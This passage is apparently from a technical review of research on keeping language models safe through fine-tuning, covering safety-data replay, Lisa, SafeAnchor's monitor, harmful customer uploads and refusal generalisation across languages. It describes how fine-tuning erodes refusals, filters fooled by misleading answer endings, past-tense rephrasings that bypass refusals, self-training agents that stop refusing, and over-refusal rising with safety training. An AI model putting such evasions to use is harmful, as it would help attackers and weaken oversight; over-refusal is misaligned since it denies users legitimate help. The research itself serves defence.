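GR-SAP brought every model below its starting rate. BeaverTails left three of the four models far less safe than fine-tuning with no safety data did, even though the researchers had removed every example labelled unsafe. Aegis helped three models but raised OLMo 2's rate from 0.95% to 2.53%. A public dataset can therefore make a model less safe even after basic cleaning, and a dataset that helps one model may not help another.

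The evidence that generated data beats good public data, such as Aegis, is weaker than the evidence that it beats BeaverTails. On Qwen2.5 and Mistral, GR-SAP and Aegis differed by about one percentage point, while results with Aegis varied by about three points between runs. GR-SAP was clearly better only on Llama 3 and OLMo 2. The Aegis examples also kept the answers that came with the dataset. Fang and colleagues did not test public prompts with answers that the model generated and revised in the same way as GR-SAP's, so it is unclear how much generating the prompts contributed.

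Task accuracy usually stayed within about one percentage point of plain fine-tuning. The exception was Mistral, whose average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on pronoun resolution, with very large differences between runs, and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions.

### Preservation and new teaching

The researchers also tested GR-SAP one stage at a time. These are the results for Llama 3, which gave harmful answers to 3.73% of requests before fine-tuning.

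| Safety data in the mixture | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28 |
| Generated requests with the model's own answers | 5.91 |
| The same, after the three filters | 5.99 |
| Filtered, with unsafe answers removed | 4.99 |
| Filtered, with unsafe answers revised | 0.58 |

Plain generative replay, which trains the model on its own answers, lowered the rate by only 0.37 points and left most of the erosion in place. Some of those answers were unsafe, so they trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Removing them helped a little more, but the rate was still above its starting level.

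Revision produced nearly all of the improvement. The revised examples teach Llama 3 to refuse requests that it answered before fine-tuning, so they can't preserve its earlier behaviour on those requests. The final rate was less than a sixth of the starting rate. GR-SAP is therefore mostly a way to give a model extra safety training during an update. Fang and colleagues present this as a strength because the method can improve a model that started out poorly aligned.

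It also fits the finding in *DataRx* that examples a model handles badly are the most useful. But the revision step both corrects the answers and raises the share of difficult requests from under 10% of the safety data to as much as half, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. On OLMo 2, which rarely gave unsafe answers, revision made almost no difference (0.50%, compared with 0.55% for the raw data).

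The balance between old and new behaviour might also explain why adding more safety data eventually led to more harmful answers. After training on school maths, Llama 3 answered 0.86% of WildJailbreak requests harmfully with 10% safety data and 8.07% with 30%. Both rates were lower than the 10.50% before fine-tuning and the 22.88% after fine-tuning without safety data. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much generated data adds noise that weakens the model's safety boundaries.

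Another possibility is that the revised examples ran out. At 30%, the maths mixture needs about 2,150 safety examples, and 1,075 of them should be revised. The filters leave at most about 17,500 requests, and the model answered fewer than a tenth of them unsafely, so there may not have been enough unsafe answers to revise. The extra examples would then repeat the model's original answers and move it back towards its original behaviour. Nobody has tested this by varying the total while keeping the proportion of revised examples fixed.

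### The judge and the missing measurement

WildGuard both selected the answers for revision and evaluated the final results. If it misclassifies some kind of harmful answer as safe, the revision step leaves those answers in the training data and the test counts the same behaviour as safe.

Fang and colleagues compared WildGuard with another judge, Llama Guard 3, but only on the models before fine-tuning. The two judges gave similar figures for Qwen2.5 (12.4% and 12.9%) and very different ones for Mistral (37.3% and 23.6%). The drop on Llama 3 from 6.28% to 0.58% is probably real, because most judges would classify a plain refusal as safe, but smaller differences are less certain.

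The researchers also did not measure over-refusal. In one of the paper's examples of a harmful answer, Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, which many people would consider a legitimate request. Revising the answer would teach the model to refuse the request, and the refusal would improve its safety score.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's supervised replay increased over-refusal even though the buffer included harmless requests. GR-SAP does not deliberately add harmless requests, so it could well increase over-refusal too.

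### Comparison with OLMo 2's real safety data

OLMo 2 was the only one of the four models whose original safety data the researchers could replay. With that data in the mixture, the average rate of harmful answers was 0.60%, compared with 0.50% for GR-SAP. The standard deviations were 0.10 and 0.04 percentage points, so the two performed about equally well.

The tie is impressive in one respect, because OLMo 2's original safety data should have had an advantage. It includes examples from WildGuard's dataset and WildJailbreak, which also supplied two of the four test sets. However, OLMo 2 lost little safety even without any safety data. Its rate rose only from 0.60% to 0.95%, so neither method had much erosion to prevent.

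Fang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that generated data can replace the original. Let the original data $C_s$ have prompts drawn from $D_s$ and answers drawn from $\mu_s$. The generated data $\hat C$ has prompts from $\hat D$ and answers from the model, $P_\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two datasets then splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(C_s \Vert \hat C) = D_{\text{KL}}(D_s \Vert \hat D) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\mu_s(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right].$$

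The first part measures how much the generated prompts differ from the original ones, and the second measures how much the model's answers differ from the original answers. The researchers argue that both differences are small, which would make the mismatch terms in Chen and colleagues' bound on the safety gap small too.

Their evidence for the first part is mixed. They used MAUVE, which scores how alike two collections of text are from 0 to 1. Compared with OLMo 2's real safety data, the generated prompts scored 0.455 alone and 0.646 with their answers. Three public datasets were less similar, averaging 0.293 for prompts alone and 0.244 with answers. But a score of 0.455 is weak evidence that the generated and real prompts differ only minimally. The first term also becomes infinite if the original data includes even one kind of prompt that the model never generates.

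The formula also assumes that the answers come straight from the model, and the researchers measured similarity using the raw data. Their argument therefore applies to the version that reduced Llama 3's harmful answers only slightly, from 6.28% to 5.91%, and not to the revised version that worked.

### Replay without a prompt

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) used generated data purely for preservation. They gave a model only the marker that begins a text and let it write freely. During fine-tuning, they penalised any change in the model's output probabilities on these samples.

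They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct while training it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The penalty prevented almost all of the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. It worked equally well with public text from the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. But when they trained the model to predict that public text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than with no replay.

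A short derivation explains the difference. Let $\pi$ be the original model and $\theta$ the model in training. On text $x$ that the original model wrote, the divergence between them is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\pi \Vert p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\pi}\left[\log p_\pi(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\pi}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

Training can't change the first term, and the second is the ordinary supervised loss. So when a model is trained on its own text, supervised replay and matching the original probabilities have the same goal on average. Supervised replay is noisier because it uses one sampled token at each position instead of the full set of probabilities.

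When the text comes from another source, supervised training teaches the model to write like that source, while matching the original model's probabilities only trains it to keep the predictions it would have made on that text before. If the result also holds for refusals, a developer with a well-behaved model and an imperfect public safety dataset should match the original model's probabilities on that dataset instead of training on the dataset's answers.

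Marek and colleagues did not measure safety, though, and their samples may not have contained much safety data. The first three samples they show are the start of a report on a clinical trial, an article about Cinderella and a Python program. Marek and colleagues avoided the chat template because developers usually don't train chat models to predict the user's messages, so the models may write them poorly. However, Xu and colleagues report good instructions even from models without that training. The chat template seems the better choice for generating safety data. In Barbero and colleagues' experiment, it produced text closer to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data than the opening marker alone did.

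Replay is also limited by the model's capacity, however good the data is. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish with replay. After pretraining on about 20 tokens per parameter, it improved its Spanish without losing English. After about 17,000 tokens per parameter, it had little spare capacity, and any improvement in Spanish made its English worse. This could matter in practice, because developers often train small models for a very long time to make them cheap to run. But most of these experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, and nobody knows how much capacity a model needs for refusals.

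### Borrowing answers from stronger models

In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, the researchers drew 100,000 instructions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct through its chat template. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every instruction, and all three models scored all nine answers. The researchers added the answer with the highest average score to the dataset.

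The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of 17% medical data and 83% replay data. The average score on four general tests was 39.0 before fine-tuning and 39.2 afterwards. When they replaced the generated dataset with each of eight public datasets in turn, the average ranged from 35.9 to 38.8.

Replacing the three-model process with a single answer from Llama gave a score of 38.8, the same as the best public dataset. Recovering the model's own kinds of instructions therefore did no better than using that dataset, and selecting better answers added 0.4 points. The paper doesn't include a model trained on the medical data alone, so it is unclear how much the model would have forgotten without the added data.

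The researchers did not measure safety either. Their scoring prompt rewards qualities such as helpfulness and relevance, so a developer adapting the method for safety data would have to change the prompt. Training on answers from several models could also replace the original model's refusal behavior with that of other models.

### Combining original and generated data

A few developers do publish their post-training data, so others can replay both kinds. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes an update to Nemotron 3 Super, an open 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. The update was meant to add Welsh, knowledge of British culture and better use of a computer terminal.

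The mixture had about 116,000 examples, of which 22% were replay. The replay included 15,000 examples from Nemotron's original training data, 8,200 with prompts from a public dataset and answers from the unmodified model, and 2,060 with the model's own step-by-step reasoning. It covered conversation, instruction-following and reasoning, with no separate set of refusals.

Drayson had first tried the approach on a 4-billion-parameter version. Its instruction-following score fell from 88.7% to 86.1% after training without generated replay, but only to 88.2% with it. Its maths score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without generated replay and to 81.1% with it. Other training settings also changed between these runs, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but the incomplete recovery led Drayson to add original data to the final mixture.

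The large model kept its maths ability and improved at following instructions. Its completion rate on AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents, fell from 78.6% to 73.4% with reasoning off and from 55.4% to 53.8% with reasoning on. The larger drop is about six tasks, so it could be due to chance. Drayson did not train the large model without replay, so it is unclear whether replay protected its safety.

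Preservation is limited by how safe the original model was. On this test, Jupiter-N was about as safe as the model it came from, which completed more than half of the harmful tasks.

### Faults, gaps and repetition

Generated data carries over the faults of the model that wrote it. Fang and colleagues' prompt led Mistral to generate a request for a passage ridiculing a specific person, and Mistral then wrote the passage. Training on that answer would reinforce the fault. A safety classifier can catch such cases, but only if its definition of harm is sound, so a developer should also read a sample of the answers it passes.

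Whole topics can be missing too. GR-SAP targets only the 38 subjects on its list, which range from terrorism to copyright. Its prompt is also limited to requests that the model refused. Self-harm is on the list, but the method is unlikely to generate a conversation in which someone describes suicidal thoughts, because that person needs a supportive answer rather than a refusal.

Qwen2.5 may show another kind of gap. Before fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers to 41.5% of WildJailbreak requests but to no more than 6.5% on any other test set. GR-SAP lowered its average over the four sets only from 12.4% to 10.7%, so the model probably still gave harmful answers to many WildJailbreak requests. This may be partly because the prompt tends to produce direct requests, while WildJailbreak includes disguised ones. That can't be the only reason, because similar data cut Llama 3's rate on WildJailbreak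 to below 1% in the maths experiments.

A model that answers the same prompt hundreds of times will repeat itself. Removing near-duplicates reduces the repetition but doesn't add requests the model never generated. Xu and colleagues found that sampling more randomly made instructions much more varied and somewhat harder, but slightly lowered their quality. It also helps to count the distinct examples left for each subject after filtering. If a subject has only a handful, the developer can write more by hand or take them from a public dataset and check the answers.

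## Replay over repeated, personalised and untrusted updates

Most of the safety experiments so far covered a single update on data the researchers had chosen. A developer may instead update a model every month, adapt it to one user every night, or train it on whatever a customer uploads. In these cases, the timing of rehearsal matters as well as its content, and the new data may be scarce, unpredictable or harmful.

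### When to rehearse

The simplest schedule shuffles safety examples into the task data, so the model trains on both throughout. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, the model trained on every safety example nine times over the three tasks, and this repetition may have contributed to the heavy over-refusal after supervised replay.

A developer can also alternate between safety training and task training, or rehearse safety data only when a test shows that safety has declined. Rehearsing on demand saves computation and avoids repeatedly training the model on refusals it hasn't lost, but it works only if the test detects the decline.

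### Alternation and drift

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, studied alternation for a service that fine-tunes models on customers' data, some of it harmful. The basic version repeats two phases:

1. Train for $K_1$ steps on the safety data alone.
2. Train for $K_2$ steps on the customer's data alone, starting from the weights that the safety phase produced.

During the second phase, nothing in the loss registers a fall in safety, so the weights can drift a long way towards a model that is good only at the customer's task. A short safety phase then undoes only part of the movement. Lisa limits this drift by adding a proximity term to both phases, which penalises distance from the weights at the start of the phase:

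$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\ L_{\text{safety}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\ L_{\text{task}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde w_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Here $w_t$ is the result of the previous task phase, $\tilde w_{t+1}$ is the result of the new safety phase and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice each phase takes its fixed number of steps towards the minimum and may not reach it.

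The earlier example of inherent conflict, with $L_{\text{safety}} = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$ and $L_{\text{task}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(v-1)^2$, shows the effect. Suppose that every phase runs until it reaches its minimum. Without the penalty, $v$ jumps to 0 in each safety phase and back to 1 in each task phase. Training ends with a task phase, so the final model has $v = 1$, as if there had been no safety data. With the penalty, the cycle settles at

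$$\tilde v = \frac{\rho}{1+2\rho}, \qquad v = \frac{1+\rho}{1+2\rho}.$$

For $\rho = 1$, these values are 1/3 and 2/3. For $\rho = 10$, they are about 0.48 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 that minimises the sum of the two losses.

Alternation alone works better when the conflict is incidental. In the earlier two-parameter example, $v$ is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at the end of successive task phases, and the damage shrinks towards zero.

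Huang and colleagues tested Lisa on Llama-2-7B, which they had safety-trained themselves. They then trained the model to classify film reviews, with 100 safety steps for every 900 task steps. The table gives percentages.

| Training | ASR, harmless data | ASR, 10% harmful data | Accuracy, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.6 | 51.6 | 95.0 |
| Safety data shuffled in | 33.8 | 43.9 | 95.2 |
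| Alternation only | 34.3 | 49.0 | 95.2 |
| Proximity term only | 31.4 | 32.3 | 87.3 |
| Lisa (both) | 34.9 | 40.2 | 94.8 |

Alternation alone barely helped and did worse than ordinary shuffling. With equal phases of 500 steps, it lowered the attack success rate only to 46.0%. The proximity term alone made the model safest but less accurate, so most of Lisa's protection seems to come from limiting how far the weights move. The safety phases allow a looser limit, so that the model can learn the task.

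Lisa made no difference on the harmless film reviews, because they caused little erosion of safety. Its effect on accuracy also depends on the task. On school maths, Lisa lowered Llama's accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9% but raised Mistral's from 24.3% to 28.0%.

### Replay triggered by a monitor

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, addressed a series of updates. Their method has four steps:

1. Before an update, use 500 safety examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that most affect the probability of the safe answers. About eight directions per layer were enough to capture 90% of the variation.
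2. During the update, remove most of the task gradient along those directions, with looser limits in layers that matter less for safety.
3. Also penalise changes in the model's output probabilities on the 500 examples, compared with its outputs before this update.
4. After the update, test the model on 200 harmful requests. If its score has fallen more than 5% below the original model's, train for 200 steps on a mixture of the safety examples and the latest task data.

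Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. The safety score, out of 100, is the average of scores for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of social bias.

| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data shuffled in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
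| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Triggered replay contributed little to this result. After three updates, removing the safety directions from the gradient raised the score from 43.6 to 82.4. The penalty on output changes, a form of distillation, added another 1.3 points, and the monitor with its replay added 1.5.

These figures measure what replay adds once projection has prevented most of the damage. Guo, Wu and Yiu did not test triggered replay on its own. Plain LoRA lost 13 points in the first update, so a monitor would probably have triggered replay after every update, and replay would have had far more damage to repair.

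With the full method, replay ran after only 3 of 15 updates, once after law and twice after code. It raised the monitor's score from 86.2 to 88.9 on average. Extending replay from 200 to 800 steps raised the score by another 0.3 points but lowered task performance by 1.1 points.

The monitor was also too lenient. Every run ended above the trigger level of 86.8 on the monitor's own test, yet the average safety score was 85.2. The monitor checks only refusals, so it can miss a decline in truthfulness or an increase in bias. With 200 requests, a measured refusal rate of 91% can also vary by chance by about four points either way, almost as much as the drop that triggers replay.

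SafeAnchor's monitor compares each model with the original, which limits the total decline over a long series of updates. A monitor that instead allowed a 5% fall from the previous version each time would permit a 40% fall over ten updates. The penalty on output changes has this weakness, because each update's reference already includes the small declines from earlier updates.

Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that mixing in safety data is insufficient. They mixed in examples from BeaverTails, which made several models less safe in Fang and colleagues' tests, and refusal examples may do little to preserve truthfulness. With better-matched examples, supervised replay prevented erosion across Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's three tasks, but it increased over-refusal, which the SafeAnchor experiments did not measure.

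### Updates on one person's data

Personalisation can make updates very small and frequent. Suppose an assistant trains each night on 20 of its user's conversations. Adding a fixed buffer of 500 safety examples would raise $r$ to 96%, so the model would learn mostly from the buffer. After a year it would have seen each safety example 365 times.

Keeping $r$ at 10% would mean adding only two safety examples a night. Two examples can't cover many kinds of harm, so the developer would need to draw different ones each time from a large pool. The developer could also collect the user's data for a few weeks before each update, so that each update could include a more varied set of safety examples.

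Replaying some stored answers may also work against a user's legitimate preferences. A crime novelist might want menacing dialogue that a public safety dataset teaches the model to refuse, and a nurse might want dosage information without warnings. A developer could reserve the buffer for limits that apply to every user and add examples of help that respects the user's preferences. Distillation has a related problem if the stored prompts cover topics where the user wants the model to behave differently.

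Nobody appears to have tested replay on a long series of updates to one person's model. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026), which describes a method for adapting a model to each user, warns that personalisation may amplify a wrongly inferred preference and must still obey safety constraints. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) replaces each user's private adapter with shared components and a code of eight numbers. Because so little changes per user, a developer might need to replay safety data only when updating the shared components, but this is untested.

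The closest evidence comes from *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), which fine-tuned 95 models, each to play a different character. Their average safety score on harmful requests fell from 98.5 to 74.8, and the risk varied with the character's traits. A safety mixture that is enough for one user may therefore be too little for another.

### Agents that train on their own experience

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined several systems in which models generate their own training data. In one of them, Absolute Zero, a model writes coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Over 200 training steps, safety on harmful requests trended steadily downwards in both 7-billion-parameter models that the study tracked, although the self-generated problems and solutions contained nothing explicitly harmful.

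The researchers also used the correct solutions from one of these runs for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model gave safe answers to 52.3% of harmful requests, compared with 63.5% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. The training method therefore affects how much the same kind of harmless data erodes safety.

Absolute Zero started from pretrained models with little or no safety training, so it is an imperfect test of how alignment erodes. But safety also fell in a system built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had safety training. A computer-use agent that had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites stopped doing both after it trained on tasks of its own.

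After self-training, Shao and colleagues tried to restore safety using direct preference optimisation on 1,000 pairs of answers. This raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its starting level. They did not test replay during self-training, but they argue that self-training makes it harder to add safety examples because it limits a developer's control over the data.

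A developer who runs the training loop can work around that obstacle by inserting safety batches between batches of self-generated data. Kaczér and colleagues didn't measure safety, but they showed that harmless supervised batches needn't interfere with reinforcement learning on maths. The safety answers should come from the original model or another trusted source, because if the current model keeps rewriting them, the replay data will degrade along with the model.

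Replay cannot prevent a decline in safety that comes from changes outside the weights. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B a memory of strategies from past tasks, and its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% with no further training. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references raised the rate to only 66.9%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) attributes this kind of decline to a bias towards action in the agent's records of harmless tasks. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that changed without weight updates failed safety tests in 32% of attempts, compared with 24% for unchanged agents. The researchers had searched for cases likely to cause failures.

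### Customers' uploads

In a fine-tuning service, the provider controls the safety data and the customer controls the rest of the training data. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) notes that providers don't repeat the expensive reinforcement learning after a customer's update, so they implicitly assume that the model's refusals will survive the update.

Replayed safety data competes with any harmful examples in the upload. Suppose a customer uploads 5,000 examples, of which 500 are harmful requests with harmful answers, and the provider adds 500 refusals of harmful requests. Refusals are only 9.1% of the mixture, but they are half of the answers to harmful requests. If the model can't distinguish the two sets of requests, it fits them best by assigning refusal a probability of about 50%. If the customer uploads 2,000 harmful examples instead, that probability falls to 20%. The provider doesn't know the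 number of harmful examples in advance, so no fixed amount of safety data is enough for every upload.

Removing harmful examples before training reduces this conflict, but filters make mistakes. Huang and colleagues' filter missed about 8% of harmful examples. Across uploads with 10% to 100% harmful data, the average attack success rate was 45.9% with plain fine-tuning, 39.1% with the filter, 39.9% with Lisa and 34.2% with both.

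A filter that accepts or rejects each example as a whole also handles mixed answers badly. An answer might open with a refusal, give harmful instructions and end with a warning. The filter must either let the model train on the harmful instructions or discard the safe parts along with them.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, tested a filter on an upload consisting entirely of harmful examples. The filter missed 3% of them, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on the examples it missed, gave safe answers to 79.2% of harmful test requests. When a misleading ending was added to every harmful answer, the filter missed 34%, and safe answers fell to 14.8%.

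Their alternative scores each answer as it unfolds. A guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, reads the answer up to token $t$ and gives a probability $q_t$ that it is safe. The loss on the answer is then

$$\sum_t \left[q_t\left(-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right) + (1-q_t)\,\mu\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta \Vert p_{\theta_0}\right)\right],$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the second term and both distributions are for the next token. In safe passages, $q_t$ is near 1 and the model learns the customer's text as usual. In unsafe passages, $q_t$ is near 0 and the loss keeps the model close to the original, $\theta_0$. To save computation, the guard model scores the answer in chunks of several words.

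With the fully harmful upload, this method gave 89.4% safe answers, compared with 79.2% for filtering and 3.3% for plain fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues also tested a more typical customer, using nine parts maths problems, one part harmful examples and one part trusted safety data. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Safe answers, Qi and colleagues' instructions | Safe answers, AdvBench requests | Maths accuracy |
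|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data mixed in | 73.9 | 89.5 | 35.0 |
| Filtering | 83.3 | 94.2 | 35.6 |
| Lisa | 83.9 | 96.5 | 16.7 |
| Token-level loss | 86.1 | 97.5 | 35.1 |

Plain mixing was the least safe of these methods. The token-level loss beat filtering by only about three points, so it is mainly useful for uploads that evade the filter. Lisa halved maths accuracy, but the researchers used its original settings, and better tuning might reduce this drop.

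The token-level method still depends on the guard model to detect harm. It also inherits the original model's weaknesses, because keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original partway through a harmful answer doesn't train it to stop. The comparison doesn't measure over-refusal, so we can't tell whether any of the gains came from refusing too much.

### What providers say they do

Providers' public documents describe checks on the data and the finished model but do not mention rehearsal. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, says the service screens the customer's data before training and rejects the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. The service then tests the finished model in simulated conversations and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful.

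OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes tests in 13 categories, such as illicit advice and self-harm, each with its own pass threshold. If a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories to target in retraining and points to its published rules for ideas for more training data. This leaves any rehearsal to the customer. Either company might add safety data without saying so. However, *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) also lists the current defences as filtering, testing and moderation during use, and treats added safety data as a separate approach.

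According to OpenAI's guide, customers can fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, so erosion could build up over several jobs. A fixed pass threshold limits the total decline on the behaviour it tests, however many updates a customer makes. It doesn't prevent erosion that leaves the score above the threshold, or erosion in situations outside the 13 categories. OpenAI is closing the service to new training jobs, but existing fine-tuned models will keep running until it retires their base models.

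## Whether safety carries over to situations that were not rehearsed

A provider's tests can miss safety erosion in situations they don't cover. A few hundred safety examples in a training mixture also cover only a tiny share of what users ask, so their value depends on whether what the model learns from them carries over to other requests.

The model may memorise the stored answers. It may learn a surface cue, such as refusing any message with words like "bomb" or "steal". Or it may keep a general rule, such as not helping people hurt others, that also covers new cases. All three produce the same behaviour on the rehearsed examples but different behaviour elsewhere.

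| Test | Memorised answers | Surface cue | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful requests | Safe only if the wording is close | Safe if the alarming words remain | Safe |
| A kind of harm absent from rehearsal | Unsafe | Safe if the requests sound alarming | Safe |
| Another language | Unsafe | Safe only if the model links the translated words to the cue | Safe if the model understands the language |
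| A long conversation that turns harmful gradually | Unsafe | Unsafe if no single message sounds alarming | Safe |
| A harmful action through a tool | Unsafe | May refuse in words and still act | No harmful action |
| Harmless look-alikes | Mostly helpful | Refuses | Helpful |

A good score on an unrehearsed test isn't enough to show that rehearsal carried over, because the original safety training may have survived there anyway. It is more informative to calculate the share of the damage that rehearsal prevented. For a set of harmful requests $T$, this is

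$$\text{protection}(T) = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{plain}}(T) - \text{ASR}_{\text{rehearsed}}(T)}{\text{ASR}_{\text{plain}}(T) - \text{ASR}_{\text{start}}(T)},$$

where the three rates come from the model after plain fine-tuning, after fine-tuning with rehearsal, and before either. In Lyu and colleagues' maths experiment with Alpaca's template, protection was 108% on direct requests, since the model ended up safer than it started. It was 76% on requests written like maths problems, so most of the benefit carried over to the unrehearsed format, but not all of it.

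### Why another English benchmark is a weak test

Checking a safety result on a second benchmark of direct English requests, as researchers often do, shows little about generalisation because the prompts are so alike. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared the prompts within AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, and found that over 45% were nearly identical to another prompt in the set. With a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive. Both benchmarks repeatedly use phrases such as "without getting caught", and other researchers have built benchmarks from them, including StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench.

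A model that had learned only the surface cue could do well on all of these. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reviews evidence that surface words trigger refusals, including of harmless prompts.

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that models trained to refuse harmful requests often complied when the same requests were put in the past tense. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests for 50 harmful behaviours also led it to refuse such requests for 50 other behaviours, but it refused more harmless requests too. Refusal training therefore seems to carry over to new subjects more readily than to new phrasings.

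### Unrehearsed kinds of harm

The strongest evidence that models learn a general rule is Zhang and colleagues' one-example repair, which restored refusals of many kinds of harmful request. The repair also worked when the damaging data combined harmful examples with an ordinary task. Memorising one answer can't explain such a broad effect, although some refusals worked less well than others.

The repair may work because fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm largely intact. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. The researchers fitted the probes to aligned models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning had raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points in 84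 of them, yet the probes still detected harmfulness.

Models also seem to use some of the same weights to produce different kinds of harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, identified weights that helped a model write one kind of harmful answer, such as malware, and set those weights, at most about 0.001% of the total, to zero. They then tested the model on a different kind of harm, excluding prompts that involved both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights found with one kind of harm substantially reduced harmful answers of almost every other kind.

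This evidence about rehearsal is indirect, because the researchers removed weights instead of training on refusals. The altered models also became more cautious overall and refused more harmless questions about financial advice. A direct test would fine-tune a model on a harmless task while rehearsing refusals on some topics, for example malware and fraud, then measure how often it refuses harmful requests on others, such as weapons and self-harm. No one appears to have published this experiment.

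### Other languages

Researchers have run closer tests with languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started from two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had disabled. They retrained each model with direct preference optimisation on pairs consisting of a refusal and a harmful answer, then tested it on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The six higher-resource languages include English, German and Spanish, and the six lower-resource ones include Polish, Slovenian and Latvian.

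| Training data | 8B: higher-resource | 8B: lower-resource | 70B: higher-resource | 70B: lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals disabled) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| 2,889 English pairs | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| 34,668 pairs in all 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training on English refusals removed most of the harmful answers in every language, but the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English data alone is insufficient. On their own 8-billion-parameter model, however, it gave a lower average rate of harmful answers than a dataset 12 times as large that covered all 12 languages. Disabling the models' refusals probably left much of their earlier multilingual safety training in place, so the English examples may have reactivated old behaviour more than they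 taught new behaviour.

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) left one language at a time out of the safety training of Gemma 2 9B and tested the model in that language. Averaged over five languages, including Bengali and Nepali, the attack success rate fell from 3.7% to 0.7% on one benchmark and from 10.1% to 3.9% on another. They updated only the weights they had linked to refusals, so ordinary training might transfer differently.

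Training in English alone carried over less well than training in several languages. On the second benchmark, Gemma's rate was 3.9% with English data and 2.3% with multilingual data, while Qwen3-8B's was 23.4% with English data and 8.3% with multilingual data. Which language the examples are in probably matters too. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that refusal directions from well-aligned languages work in many others, unlike those from poorly aligned languages.

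Safety tests in English can overstate or understate how safely a model behaves in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers to 200 English requests but answered 13.7% of the translated versions harmfully. Llama-3.3-70B's rate was 13.0% in English and only 5.3% in translation. The translated versions also replaced some of the harmful terms, so language wasn't the only difference. In the same study, smaller models trained on multilingual safety data improved almost as much in languages absent from the training as in those included.

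Their results also suggest that the models had partly learned to refuse prompts phrased like harmful ones, even when the content was safe. Each harmless test prompt was a harmful one with the dangerous terms replaced by safe ones. After supervised safety training, Olmo-3-7B refused 28.4% of these prompts, up from 2.7%, and further preference training lowered this only to 19.8%. Some of the refusals may have been reasonable, however, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

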